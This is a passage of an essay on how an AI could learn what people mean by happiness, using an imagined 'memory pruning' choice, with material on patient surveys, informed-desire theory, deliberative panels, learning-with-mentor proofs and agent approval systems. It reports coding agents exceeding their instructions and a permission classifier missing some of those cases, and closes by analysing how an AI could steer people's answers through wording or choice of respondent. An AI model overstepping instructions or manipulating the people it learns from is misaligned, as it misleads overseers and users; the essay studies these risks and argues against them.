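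Patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner and so been left out. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) reduced this problem in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* by following the same people over time. They surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and 2013, and nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation, and Their Implications*. Patients who died before the second survey were still missing from the comparison.

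These results are good evidence that outsiders underestimate such lives, but they don't help much with choosing between F and L. Bruno and colleagues used a scale that let patients answer according to their feelings, a broader view of their lives, or both. Only half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Some who rated themselves +3 may have feared further brain damage, while others with the same rating may have been fairly content from day to day without thinking that their lives should go on much longer.

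Locked-in patients can rarely return to their old lives, but some people have lived with a colostomy and then without one. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients by post and 567 members of the public online. Of the patients, 100 had had their colostomies reversed. The researchers used time trade-off, a method that measures how much of their remaining life people would give up to live without a condition.

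Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as people who had never had one. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients may have relied on a theory of how the colostomy must have affected them, instead of remembering how they had felt. However, the current and former patients were different people. Surgeons can't reverse every colostomy, and the patients who chose a reversal may have been the ones who hated their colostomy most.

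Other studies show that people remember some illnesses more accurately than others. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered their earlier condition on seven of ten scales as worse than they had reported at the time. Their average score for ability to work and do everyday tasks was 72 out of 100 at the time and 41 in memory. In *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures*, people who had had a hip or knee replaced remembered their earlier health almost exactly as they had reported it. The match was closest for questions about the joint itself. This suggests that an AI should ask experienced people about specific things, such as how often they felt bored, before it asks them to judge a whole life.

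Experience may also matter less when a change is small. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, about 200 patients with this bowel disease and 221 members of the public rated the same descriptions of it on a scale where full health is 1. Patients rated severe disease with active fistulas (abnormal channels near the anus) at 0.69 on average, and the public rated it at 0.59. Both groups rated mild disease with fistulas at 0.80. If memory pruning is similar, people with no special experience could judge the loss of one song reasonably well but would be less reliable about the loss of every repeated pleasure.

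Nobody is a competent judge of memory pruning, but some people have experienced parts of it. In 2015, Daniela Palombo and colleagues described three healthy adults who had never been able to relive events from their past, though they held jobs and had ordinary relationships. They could tell an AI what it is like to have friends without vivid shared memories, but they couldn't compare it with any other kind of life. The British musician Clive Wearing lost almost all ability to form memories after a brain infection in 1985. He greeted his wife with joy each time she came into the room, as if after a long absence, and filled diaries with anguished claims that he had just woken up for the first time. The damage to his memory went far beyond pruning, and he couldn't compare his life before and after the infection either.

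### The person afterwards

A pruned person would know what the life was like but would have forgotten much of what it replaced, so her approval might come from the change itself. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that he would think heroin was an excellent idea if he were addicted to it. He doesn't regard that as a reason for anyone to give him heroin now.

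Philosophers have debated a similar case in dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy every day. He imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment if she reached this condition. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern making a success of one's life as a whole, and argued that doctors should respect Margo's earlier decision. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should serve Margo as she is now, enjoying herself and with no memory of the document.

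This dispute is close to the choice between F and L, but nobody chose Margo's dementia, and her doctors have to care for the person she has become. An AI still deciding whether to prune has no such person to care for. If it counts the approval of someone only the pruning would create, it can justify almost any change that makes people pleased with the result.

Philosophers and economists use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that people have adjusted to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have warned that very poor people may report being satisfied because they have stopped hoping for anything better. Elizabeth Barnes objected in 2009 that people too readily use this idea to dismiss what disabled people report about their lives. Everyone's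 preferences adapt to circumstances, so someone who calls a disabled person's contentment mere adaptation has usually already assumed that the disability is bad.

Barnes's objection is a good reason to believe locked-in patients who report being happy. They also remember their former lives well enough to use the best period as the top of a scale. A pruned person could not make that comparison, because the AI would have removed the memories she needed. We therefore have a reason to doubt her approval without assuming that a pruned life is a bad one.

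The AI therefore has to test later consent separately, by estimating how likely she would be to approve if she had meant L all along. If she would approve almost regardless of what she had meant, the AI learns very little from her approval. The table uses invented probabilities for a person who is equally likely to have meant F or L.

| When she approves | Chance if she meant F | Chance if she meant L | Probability of F after she approves |
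|---|---|---|---|
| While her memories are faded | 95% | 90% | 0.51 |
| After the AI has restored them | 90% | 30% | 0.75 |

Pruning is the better plan only if the probability of F is above 0.6. Approval from someone whose memories are still faded doesn't raise the probability that high, even though more than nine out of ten people would approve. Approval given after the memories are restored does raise it above 0.6, and a trial that ended by asking for approval at that point would be worth 0.9, minus the burden of the trial.

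An AI could run such a trial with a single song. It would keep a copy of the faded memories, restore them on a date set in advance, and only then ask her to decide. If the trial continued until she asked to stop, it might never end, because she would have forgotten her reasons for stopping. The colostomy study suggests that she might misremember the trial afterward, so the AI should record her moods during it and show her the record before she decides.

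The length of the trial matters too. Bruno and colleagues recommend that people who have recently developed locked-in syndrome and ask to die should wait until their well-being has settled, which can take a year. A week with a favourite song that always felt new would probably be delightful, but it might reveal little about how the person would feel in the tenth year. If the AI can't reliably restore a memory, it can't offer a trial and must rely on the consent the person gives beforehand.

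### An imagined, fully informed self

Ideally the AI would ask someone who had both the person's authority over her life and experience of the alternatives. Philosophers have tried to describe such a respondent. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea to Mill's competent judges. The best-known version is Peter Railton's 1986 proposal that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error.

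Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a version of him who knew this would want him to drink clear liquids. The informed self advises the actual self instead of choosing for himself because the two may need different things. For example, an informed self who knew a cinema's programme would have no reason to look it up, but would advise the actual Lonnie to do so.

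In memory pruning, the informed self would have to know firsthand what it is like both to keep one's memories and to lose them. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that nobody could do this for very different lives. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of deliberate insensitivity does. To appreciate each life fully, an advisor would have to become the kind of person who lives it. An advisor who could become both would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Rosati adds that even if such an advisor existed, the actual person might not care what the advisor wanted.

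David Sobel had published related objections in 1994, which Luke Muehlhauser and his pseudonymous co-author crazy88 summarise in the LessWrong post. Sobel argued that a person's informed self would give different advice at different times in her life, with no obvious way to decide which advice counts. He also considered an informed self who lives every possible life in turn, forgets each one before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He thought that suddenly remembering a life might be nothing like living it, and that the process might drive her insane. If she stayed sane, she might be so used to perfection that she would think her ordinary self better off dead.

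Sobel's procedure works especially badly for memory pruning, because it depends on memory. In the pruned life, each hearing of a song is enjoyable because the person has forgotten the earlier ones. When the informed self recovers her memories, she remembers a thousand "first" hearings at once, which is unlike anything the pruned person felt. She also decides with a complete past to look back on, so she already has what L values.

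Several replies lower the standard the advisor must meet. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate, points out that Sobel's argument requires an advisor who never makes a mistake. If she may sometimes be wrong, as any good judge of everyday choices is, she doesn't need to have lived every life. One commenter adds that if equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, the lives may have no ranking. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that her advisor is hard to imagine, and suggests that Rosati could accept an advisor who knows as much as the actual person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the advisor against Rosati, partly by arguing that someone with a good enough memory could appreciate conflicting points of view.

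crazy88 and Muehlhauser were writing about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. They note that an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for someone, whereas Railton was trying to define it. They suggest that the AI simulate many versions of a person, each developed in a different way, and let them vote and bargain. This avoids the problem of choosing one version and doesn't involve amnesia. But no member of this parliament would have lived all the lives under discussion, the AI would have to choose the members, and detailed simulations might themselves be beings that it could harm.

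A more practical difficulty is that the AI can't consult a fully informed self and has to predict what she would say. If the person has no settled view about F and L, the prediction depends on how the AI models that self, and the AI could easily mistake its own assumptions for her advice.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, suggests a way to limit this. He imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and who now wants the actual self to convert too. The actual self has no good reason to obey. Shemmer argues that an informed self should give only advice whose justification the person, or someone she reasonably trusts, could in principle see. An AI can apply this rule by giving the real person the imagined self's reasons as arguments. If the imagined self favours pruning because familiar songs become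 dull, the real person can decide whether that matters to her. If the AI can give no reason except that a better-informed version of her would approve, it should ignore the prediction.

### Experts

Real experts are easier to consult than imagined ones. Philosophers have spent centuries on questions like the choice between F and L, and might be expected to give more consistent answers than other people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 with moral puzzles such as the trolley problem. In one case, somebody diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In another, somebody stops the trolley by pushing a person in front of it. The order in which the cases were presented affected professional philosophers' judgements at least as much as other people's, and also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

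Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran another study in 2015 to test whether philosophers would do better if they thought harder. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case, but this didn't reduce the effects of order and wording. Those effects were just as large for philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, and for those who claimed expertise on that specific issue. An AI should therefore test a philosopher's answer for stability as it would anyone else's. These studies don't show that philosophers reason badly in general, since the cases were designed to pull people in two directions.

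Clinical experts have a different weakness, which is that they can misjudge what affects patients most. In *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy-related problems and their impact on quality of life*, 156 surgeons, nurses, trainees and medical students from 17 countries chose the problems they thought affected colostomy patients most. Almost 80% included how often patients had to change the bag, which was not among the seven problems in a score based on patients' own answers. When the participants ranked how badly the problems in that score affected patients, about half gave rankings that matched the patients' poorly. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that carers and relatives also tend to think locked-in patients' lives are worse than the patients do.

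Experts are more useful for preparing a question than for answering it. A neurologist can say whether fading one memory would damage others, and a philosopher may notice an interpretation that the AI has missed. Neither has any special authority to decide whether a stranger's happiness should include her past.

### Groups that deliberate

Ordinary people can also prepare for a difficult question together. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced information, talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts, and then answer again. Citizens' assemblies work similarly but usually meet for longer and produce recommendations. In France, 184 citizens chosen by lot met over nine weekends in 2022 and 2023 to discuss the law on the end of life. About three quarters supported legalising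 some form of assisted dying.

Most members of the French assembly had never lived in the conditions they were considering, and the same would be true of a panel on memory pruning. Deliberation gives people time to hear from those who know more, and they may discover that they have been using "happiness" in different senses. But discussion can also make people more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change and other political issues in groups that were mostly liberal or mostly conservative. Most groups moved further in the direction they already favoured, and their members' private opinions became more alike. Random selection and a moderator are meant to prevent this, but no group can include people who have already lived an unprecedented life.

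Discussion also makes it harder to count answers as separate pieces of evidence. If two respondents talk first and the second adopts the first one's view, the second answer repeats any mistake in the first and adds no evidence. A panel's members should therefore answer privately before they meet and again afterwards. The initial answers show how many people reached a view separately, and comparing them with the later ones shows how information and argument changed people's views.

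Language models can let far more people take part. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a system they had tested with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group wrote their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the likely winner. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

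A statement that everybody can accept may not answer the AI's question, though. A group split between F and L might agree that pleasure and memory both matter, and the AI would be no closer to an answer. For memory pruning, it would be more useful to state what the members still disagree about and why.

In early 2025, the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried a larger and simpler approach with help from Jigsaw, a technology group at Google. Nearly 8,000 residents submitted ideas for the city's future and voted on one another's, casting more than a million votes, and a language model helped to summarise the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. The residents chose to take part, so they may not have been typical, and they were judging familiar things such as traffic and restaurants. High agreement on such topics is weak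 evidence that the same method would produce a considered answer about a life without lasting memories.

Some people may not want to take part if an AI runs the discussion. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) described deliberation to a representative sample of 1,850 Germans, with either people or an AI doing the same supporting tasks. Respondents were less willing to join when an AI did these tasks, and they expected a worse discussion. People who saw AI as risky were more reluctant. An AI-run panel on memory pruning might therefore lose many of the people most likely to object to pruning, so it should at least offer them a discussion led by a person.

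### Matching the respondent to the decision

If the decision is about one person's life, she should make it. The AI should give her reports from people who have lived parts of the new life, have experts check the description of that life, and offer a trial if it can undo the change. She can refuse at any point. The AI shouldn't treat her approval during the trial as permission to continue, and should ask her again after restoring her memories.

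When a policy would affect many people, the AI should first check whether they all need the same one. If a care home offers pruning, each resident can decide for herself, and a majority can't consent on behalf of someone who refuses. Other questions need a common answer, such as whether the home should offer pruning at all, or whether one sister may fade a memory that the other relies on her to share. For these, the AI should ask a random sample of everyone affected, with extra places for people who have relevant experience and for those with most to lose. Participants should answer privately, discuss the question together, and then answer again.

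People who do not yet exist can't refuse, and how they are raised can easily produce their later approval. Children whose memories had always faded would probably grow up content with that life, whatever they would have preferred otherwise. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, so adults should not close off important choices before a child can make them. Someone who grows up with lasting memories can choose to let them fade later, but someone who never had them can't recover her childhood. The AI should therefore leave future people's memories alone until they can answer for themselves. If this is wrong, they will miss having songs always feel new, but only until they choose pruning.

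## Keeping the number of questions within what people can answer

To find out whether one person wants her memories of one song to fade, the AI may have to interview her twice, run a trial and show her a record of her moods. That much effort is reasonable for one decision, but an AI that could change people's lives in a thousand ways would need a thousand such answers, and giving them would leave people little time for anything else.

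### Why a stronger AI has more to ask

A more capable AI reaches situations that a weaker one would never meet, and its actions separate more of the features that usually occur together. An AI that can only play songs can't separate contentment from memory, but one that can fade memories can. If it can also provide artificial friends, it can separate having company from being known by other people.

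A faster AI makes more decisions for each hour that a person can spend answering its questions. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions an hour and has doubts about 2% of them, so it asks two questions an hour. If it speeds up to 10,000 decisions an hour and still has doubts about 2%, it will ask 200 questions an hour, or more than three a minute.

The number of possible lives grows even faster. If four features usually accompany happiness and each can be present or absent, there are 16 kinds of life. With ten features, there are 1,024. An AI that had learned only from lives with all ten would have no examples of the other 1,023 kinds.

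The number of questions needed depends on how people's concept of happiness works. Suppose happiness requires some of the ten features and not the others. There are 1,024 possible lists of requirements, and each is a reading that fits the familiar lives, but ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. For each feature, such as memory, the AI describes a life that lacks only that feature and asks whether it could be a happy one.

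People may not judge each feature of a life separately, though. Someone might accept fading memories if she kept her friends, and solitude if she kept her memories, but refuse to lose both. If people can judge every combination of features differently, each answer may apply to only one combination, and the AI would need 1,023 answers to cover ten features instead of ten answers.

Both counts hold only if every answer is right. An answer that is right 70% of the time carries only about 0.12 bits of information. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely readings takes 10 bits, so the AI would need at least about 84 such answers. It could get close to that minimum only with an elaborate scheme of overlapping questions. If it instead asked many people each of the ten questions and followed the majority, it would need 37 answers to each question, or 370 in all, to be about 95% sure that all ten results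 were right.

These figures also assume that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose the wording of each question has a one in ten chance of misleading most of the people who hear it. Then the chance of getting all ten features right can't rise above about 35%, however many people the AI asks, so it would learn more by trying a second wording than by asking a thirty-eighth person.

### Learners that gradually stop asking

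Computer scientists have proved that a learner can sometimes ask for help less and less often without becoming dangerous. In these proofs, the help comes from a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that shows the learner what to do.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that keeps many models of the world and of its mentor. It takes the most probable world models, enough to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and chooses the plan whose worst case among them is best. It also draws one world model and one mentor model at random, favouring the more probable ones. If these predict that the mentor would do better than the learner's worst case, by more than a random margin, the learner lets the mentor decide.

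Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of handing over falls towards zero, while the learner's results become at least as good as the mentor's. If the learner is pessimistic enough, it will also very probably never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. But the proof requires the learner's models to include the true world and the mentor's actual way of deciding, and an AI that had listed F but not L would fail this condition. The calculations are also far too demanding to carry out. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) obtained a similar fall in questions for a learner that only imitates someone, again assuming that its models include that person's way of acting.

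Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a simpler design. The learner's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes from the start that a huge loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little benefit in trying anything new that might bring such a loss. A mentor takes over whenever the learner's expected reward falls to −1 or below. The learner also follows a mentor for a while at random moments, which become rarer over time, to learn better strategies.

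The average number of takeovers for safety stays below a fixed limit, however long the learner runs. But the number of steps it spends following mentors at random grows roughly as T^(2/3) log T, where T is the total number of steps. Between a million steps and a billion, the share of steps that involve a mentor would fall by about 85%, but the mentor's total work would rise about 150-fold. That is manageable if the billion steps take a thousand times as long. If the AI has instead become faster, the same people have to do 150 times the work in the same number of hours.

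Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that some learners can never safely stop asking. They imagine a line of situations divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and the mentor's answer there doesn't help the learner in any other section. A learner that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each mistake carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but over enough rounds a catastrophe becomes nearly certain, even though the mentor could have avoided it every time.

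They also show that the learner can succeed if the mentor follows a rule from a family simple enough to learn from examples. Their algorithm asks at random intervals and whenever a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. Over time, the rate at which it asks falls towards zero, as does the gap between its risk of catastrophe and the mentor's. This requires that an action safe in one situation be nearly as safe in similar ones.

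The two results correspond to the two ways of counting questions about happiness. If people's verdicts follow from a short list of requirements, an AI can learn the list and stop asking. If every combination of features has its own verdict, the AI has to ask about each combination, like the learner that has to ask about each section of the line. Armstrong's view that people have pieces of values, many of which conflict, suggests that the real situation is somewhere between these two cases.

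*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to learners that have to earn rewards as well as avoid disasters. The number of questions grows at most roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The following limits leave out constants.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
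|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

These limits are for the worst case, and a real learner might ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that their learner starts with no data, and that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number. A language model already has data about ordinary lives, so it could skip most questions about them, but that data wouldn't let it skip questions about unprecedented situations.

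### Whether people can be the mentors

In all these proofs, the main standard for the learner is how well its mentor does. If a person has no view about F and L and guesses, a learner that does as well as she does may have learned only to reproduce her guesses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also assume that the mentor's policy never changes, but someone asked about memory pruning may form her view during the conversation and change it a month later.

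The kind of mistake matters too. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) includes simulations of learners whose expert is often wrong. An expert who made random mistakes slowed the learning and, in the worst case, gave no help. An expert whose choices consistently suited a different world could leave the learner worse off than starting without one. If people all imagine pruned lives in the same misleading way, they would be closer to the second expert, even if everyone answered sincerely.

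People could probably do the safety part of the mentor's job even if they don't know what they mean by happiness. Ebtekar and Cohen require a mentor to know a safe action, but not to recognise every dangerous one. A person who can't choose between F and L can still tell the AI to leave her memories alone, which scores 6 under either reading.

The drawback is that the AI may never prune. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their learner can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it avoids both unless a mentor tries them first. If people meant F, they would lose 4 points for as long as nobody tried pruning. More adventurous mentors could reduce that loss, but the safety guarantee depends on mentors never causing a disaster. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application when no nearly safe mentor is available.

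### How often agents ask and how people respond

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, already have to decide when to interrupt people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use its programming assistant, Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the assistant asked for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more than twice as often as users interrupted it on those complex tasks.

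Anthropic cautions that the assistant may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. The data therefore show that the assistant asks more questions as tasks get harder, but not that it asks the right ones. The data also come from programming, where the user generally knows what the program is for.

Human supervision became less common as tasks got harder. Among agents that other companies and developers built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that checking every step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that harder tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

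New users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rises to more than 40% with experience, at roughly 750 sessions according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the assistant's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

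That is a sensible way to supervise programming, because users can see a mistake and usually undo it. The company used its own model to classify the actions of outside developers' agents, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. The same approach would work badly for memory pruning, which people may be unable to notice or undo.

Users who keep the approval prompts accept 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times, and calls this approval fatigue. Most of the requests may deserve approval, so the 93% doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. At that rate, though, a person who approved everything automatically would look much like one who read each request carefully.

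In the memory-pruning example, automatic approval quickly removes the value of a question. Suppose a person answers correctly 90% of the time when she reads requests attentively, which makes the question worth 1.5 points. If she approves half of all requests without reading them, the value falls to 0.25. If she approves 60% that way, the value is zero, because her approval no longer makes F likely enough to justify pruning.

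An AI that measures the burden of a question only by the time it takes to answer will ask too many, because each question can also affect how well people answer the ones that follow. Ten trivial requests in a morning might take only a few seconds each and still leave a person too inattentive to answer a later question about her memories.

### Asking about principles

One answer about a principle can replace many answers about cases. If someone says that the AI must never fade a memory she shares with another person, the AI doesn't have to ask about each song, meal and holiday. Similarly, ten answers about which features happiness requires would replace 1,023 answers about kinds of life.

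But people answer general questions about well-being less reliably than questions about specific plans, and a principle can split into several meanings as easily as happiness can. For example, it may be unclear whether someone shares a memory of a concert with the strangers who sat around them. Anthropic gives an example of the same problem in programming, where a user asks the assistant to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program. The assistant tries to delete branches from a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

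Broad permissions are riskier than broad refusals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. This mode ignores any earlier rule that lets the assistant run any code, but it keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a program that tidies code. The broad rules would otherwise allow the commands that can do the most damage.

An AI should treat principles about memory similarly. It can apply "never fade memories I share" to every case that might count as shared. But it should apply "you may fade memories of music" only to the kinds of music and memory the person had in mind, because a mistaken permission does more harm than a mistaken refusal. It can test either principle by working out two or three consequences that might surprise her and asking her about them.

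### Waiting until a decision depends on the answer

Many of the 1,023 unfamiliar kinds of life will never be possible, or no one will want to create them. Armstrong argues that an AI needs to resolve only the ambiguities it encounters. He gives the example of an industrial robot that sorts two kinds of object. If people remove the odd ones beforehand, the robot doesn't need a complete theory of what belongs to each kind, only a way to deal with any they miss.

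Waiting also lets people answer questions about happiness with better information. By the time pruning is practical, the AI can describe it in more detail, and some people may have tried something similar.

If the AI waits until it needs an answer immediately, it won't have time to check that the answer is stable or to run a trial. A trial with a single song might take months. The AI should therefore ask when a plan first becomes a serious possibility, early enough to finish the whole process.

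In the meantime, the AI must not make one of the answers harder to act on. Suppose it reorganises a care home expecting residents to accept pruning, and stops keeping photographs and diaries. A resident who later says she meant L would still have her memories, but would have lost much of what helps her recall them.

### Asking a sample

To learn how people in general use the word "happiness", the AI can ask a random sample of them. A sample of 400 usually gives a percentage within about 5 points of the true one, whether the population is a town of 10,000 or a country of 10 million, so the number of questions about meaning doesn't have to grow with the population. Sampling doesn't reduce the number of requests for permission, though, because the people sampled can't consent on anyone else's behalf.

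The AI could also make many decisions itself and ask people to check a random selection. This works well only when mistakes are frequent. If one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong, people who check 300 at random have a 74% chance of finding no serious mistakes. They would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A better selection includes every decision that is irreversible or unlike anything people have checked before, plus a random share of the rest. The algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell also combines random and unfamiliar cases. The random share matters because the AI may not recognise that a case is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is limited by its assumption that the learner can measure perfectly how similar two situations are.

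### Predicting the answers

The most ambitious way to ask people fewer questions is to have a model predict their answers. Claude Code's auto mode already does this for permissions. Routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. For riskier ones, a model compares the user's requests with what the assistant is about to do and judges whether the user authorised it. Several subscription plans now use this system by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

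Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' assistants, and the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases, which the company had also collected, in which an assistant had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose, for example, that users would object to 100 of every 10,000 actions. The system would block about 83 of those, along with 40 harmless ones, and let the other 17 through. It would also remove nearly all the interruptions. Anthropic considers this tradeoff a clear improvement for people who would otherwise run the assistant with no checks, and arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully.

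In most of the misses the company examined, the system had recognised the danger but overestimated what the user had agreed to. Sometimes it took the user's approval of an earlier, similar action to cover the new one. A model that predicted answers about memory pruning could easily make the same mistake. It might wrongly treat someone's permission to fade one song as permission to fade a second, or even every repeated pleasure.

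People can check the predictions by answering a sample of the same questions before they see what the model predicted. If their answers differ from the predictions, the AI should find out how often people give the same answer when asked again. Someone who repeats her answer 80% of the time can't confirm a prediction more reliably than that. And if she has no preference, her answers will vary while the model keeps giving a definite one, which the AI could mistake for a preference of hers.

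| Way to save questions | What it saves | Main risk | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about principles | Repeated questions about similar cases | A broad permission covers something nobody considered | Refusals |
| Postpone | Questions about lives that never become possible | Too little time for a careful answer | Plans the AI can foresee well in advance |
| Sample | Questions that grow with the population | Rare mistakes stay hidden | Finding out what people mean by a word |
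| Predict | Most routine requests for approval | Old consent stretches to new actions | Familiar, reversible actions |

Memory pruning is unfamiliar, and it can't be reversed unless the AI can restore memories. Predicting how residents of a care home would answer could help the AI decide whom to approach first, since those likely to refuse needn't spend time on a trial. These predictions shouldn't replace anyone's own answer.

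### When there are more questions than answers

Even with these savings, an AI that keeps becoming more capable may find new ways to change people's lives faster than people can consider them. Suppose a care home resident is willing to think carefully about one such question a month, and the AI comes up with five plans a month that need her answer. It can ask the most valuable question first, but four plans will be left over every month.

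Asking faster would make her answers worse. Acting on predictions would expose her to mistakes she might never discover. The remaining choice is for the AI to leave the other four plans alone and introduce unprecedented changes only as fast as she can answer carefully.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies this kind of restraint in learners without a mentor, since a capable mentor can be too expensive to consult at scale. The learner already has a policy that works in familiar situations and can decline to act in others. If every situation is far from its past experience, it has no safe way to find out where acting would help. An AI that declines to prune is in a better position, because the lives it leaves alone are familiar and it knows how to be useful in them.

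Each delay does lose the 2 points that a perfect answer would have been worth. But the AI can still offer pruning next year, whereas it may be unable to restore a memory that someone agreed to lose at the end of a long list of questions.

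## Stopping the AI from steering the answers

An AI that asks people what they mean by happiness also decides when to ask, how to describe the plan and what to mention first. These choices can change the answer by accident, through framing effects. If the AI's success depends on what people say, it also has a reason to influence them deliberately, because some answers are easier to satisfy than others.

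### What an easy answer is worth

Suppose the AI's designers let a person's reply set its goal. If she says F, the AI prunes her memories and scores 10; if she says L, it leaves them alone and scores 6. The AI therefore scores 4 points more when she says F, regardless of what she meant.

Now suppose it can choose between two wordings. A flattering one, which dwells on how fresh every song would feel, brings the answer F 80% of the time. A plain one brings F 30% of the time. The AI's expected scores are:

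flattering: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2

plain: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2

The AI will choose the flattering wording, although the extra 2 points aren't evidence about the person, who is the same whichever question she hears. If she was equally likely to have meant F or L, and her reply is unrelated to what she meant, pruning is worth only 5 to her on average. She gets an expected 5.2 with the flattering question and 5.7 with the plain one, but would have had 6 if the AI had never asked.

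An AI that treats her reply as evidence has no such incentive. It assumes that what she meant was already settled before it spoke, and uses the reply to update its probabilities. If the wording alone determines the reply, hearing F leaves the probability of F at 0.5, so the AI leaves her memories alone and gains nothing by asking. It does better with a wording that draws different answers from people who meant F and people who meant L. The table splits the two overall figures, 80% and 30%, using invented but plausible numbers.

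| Wording | Say F if they meant F | Say F if they meant L | Probability of F after hearing F | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 85% | 75% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Plain | 50% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.7 |

This AI prefers the plain question. It also can't expect any question to raise the probability of F on average. With the plain wording, the probability of F rises to 0.83 in 30% of cases and falls to 0.36 in the other 70%, so the average is still 0.5. If a wording produces more answers of F, each of those answers is weaker evidence for F.

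The protection depends on the AI correctly estimating how strongly a question's wording affects people's answers. If it mistook the flattering question for a neutral one, it would take the 80% agreement at face value and prune.

### A child choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The main example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. The child can ask either parent, who answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts that answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking rewards come more easily.

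Whether asking a parent which career to choose counts as learning depends on what the parents would say. If they agree, and the child doesn't know which career they favour, asking either of them tells the child a fact about its family. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its own career by choosing whom to ask.

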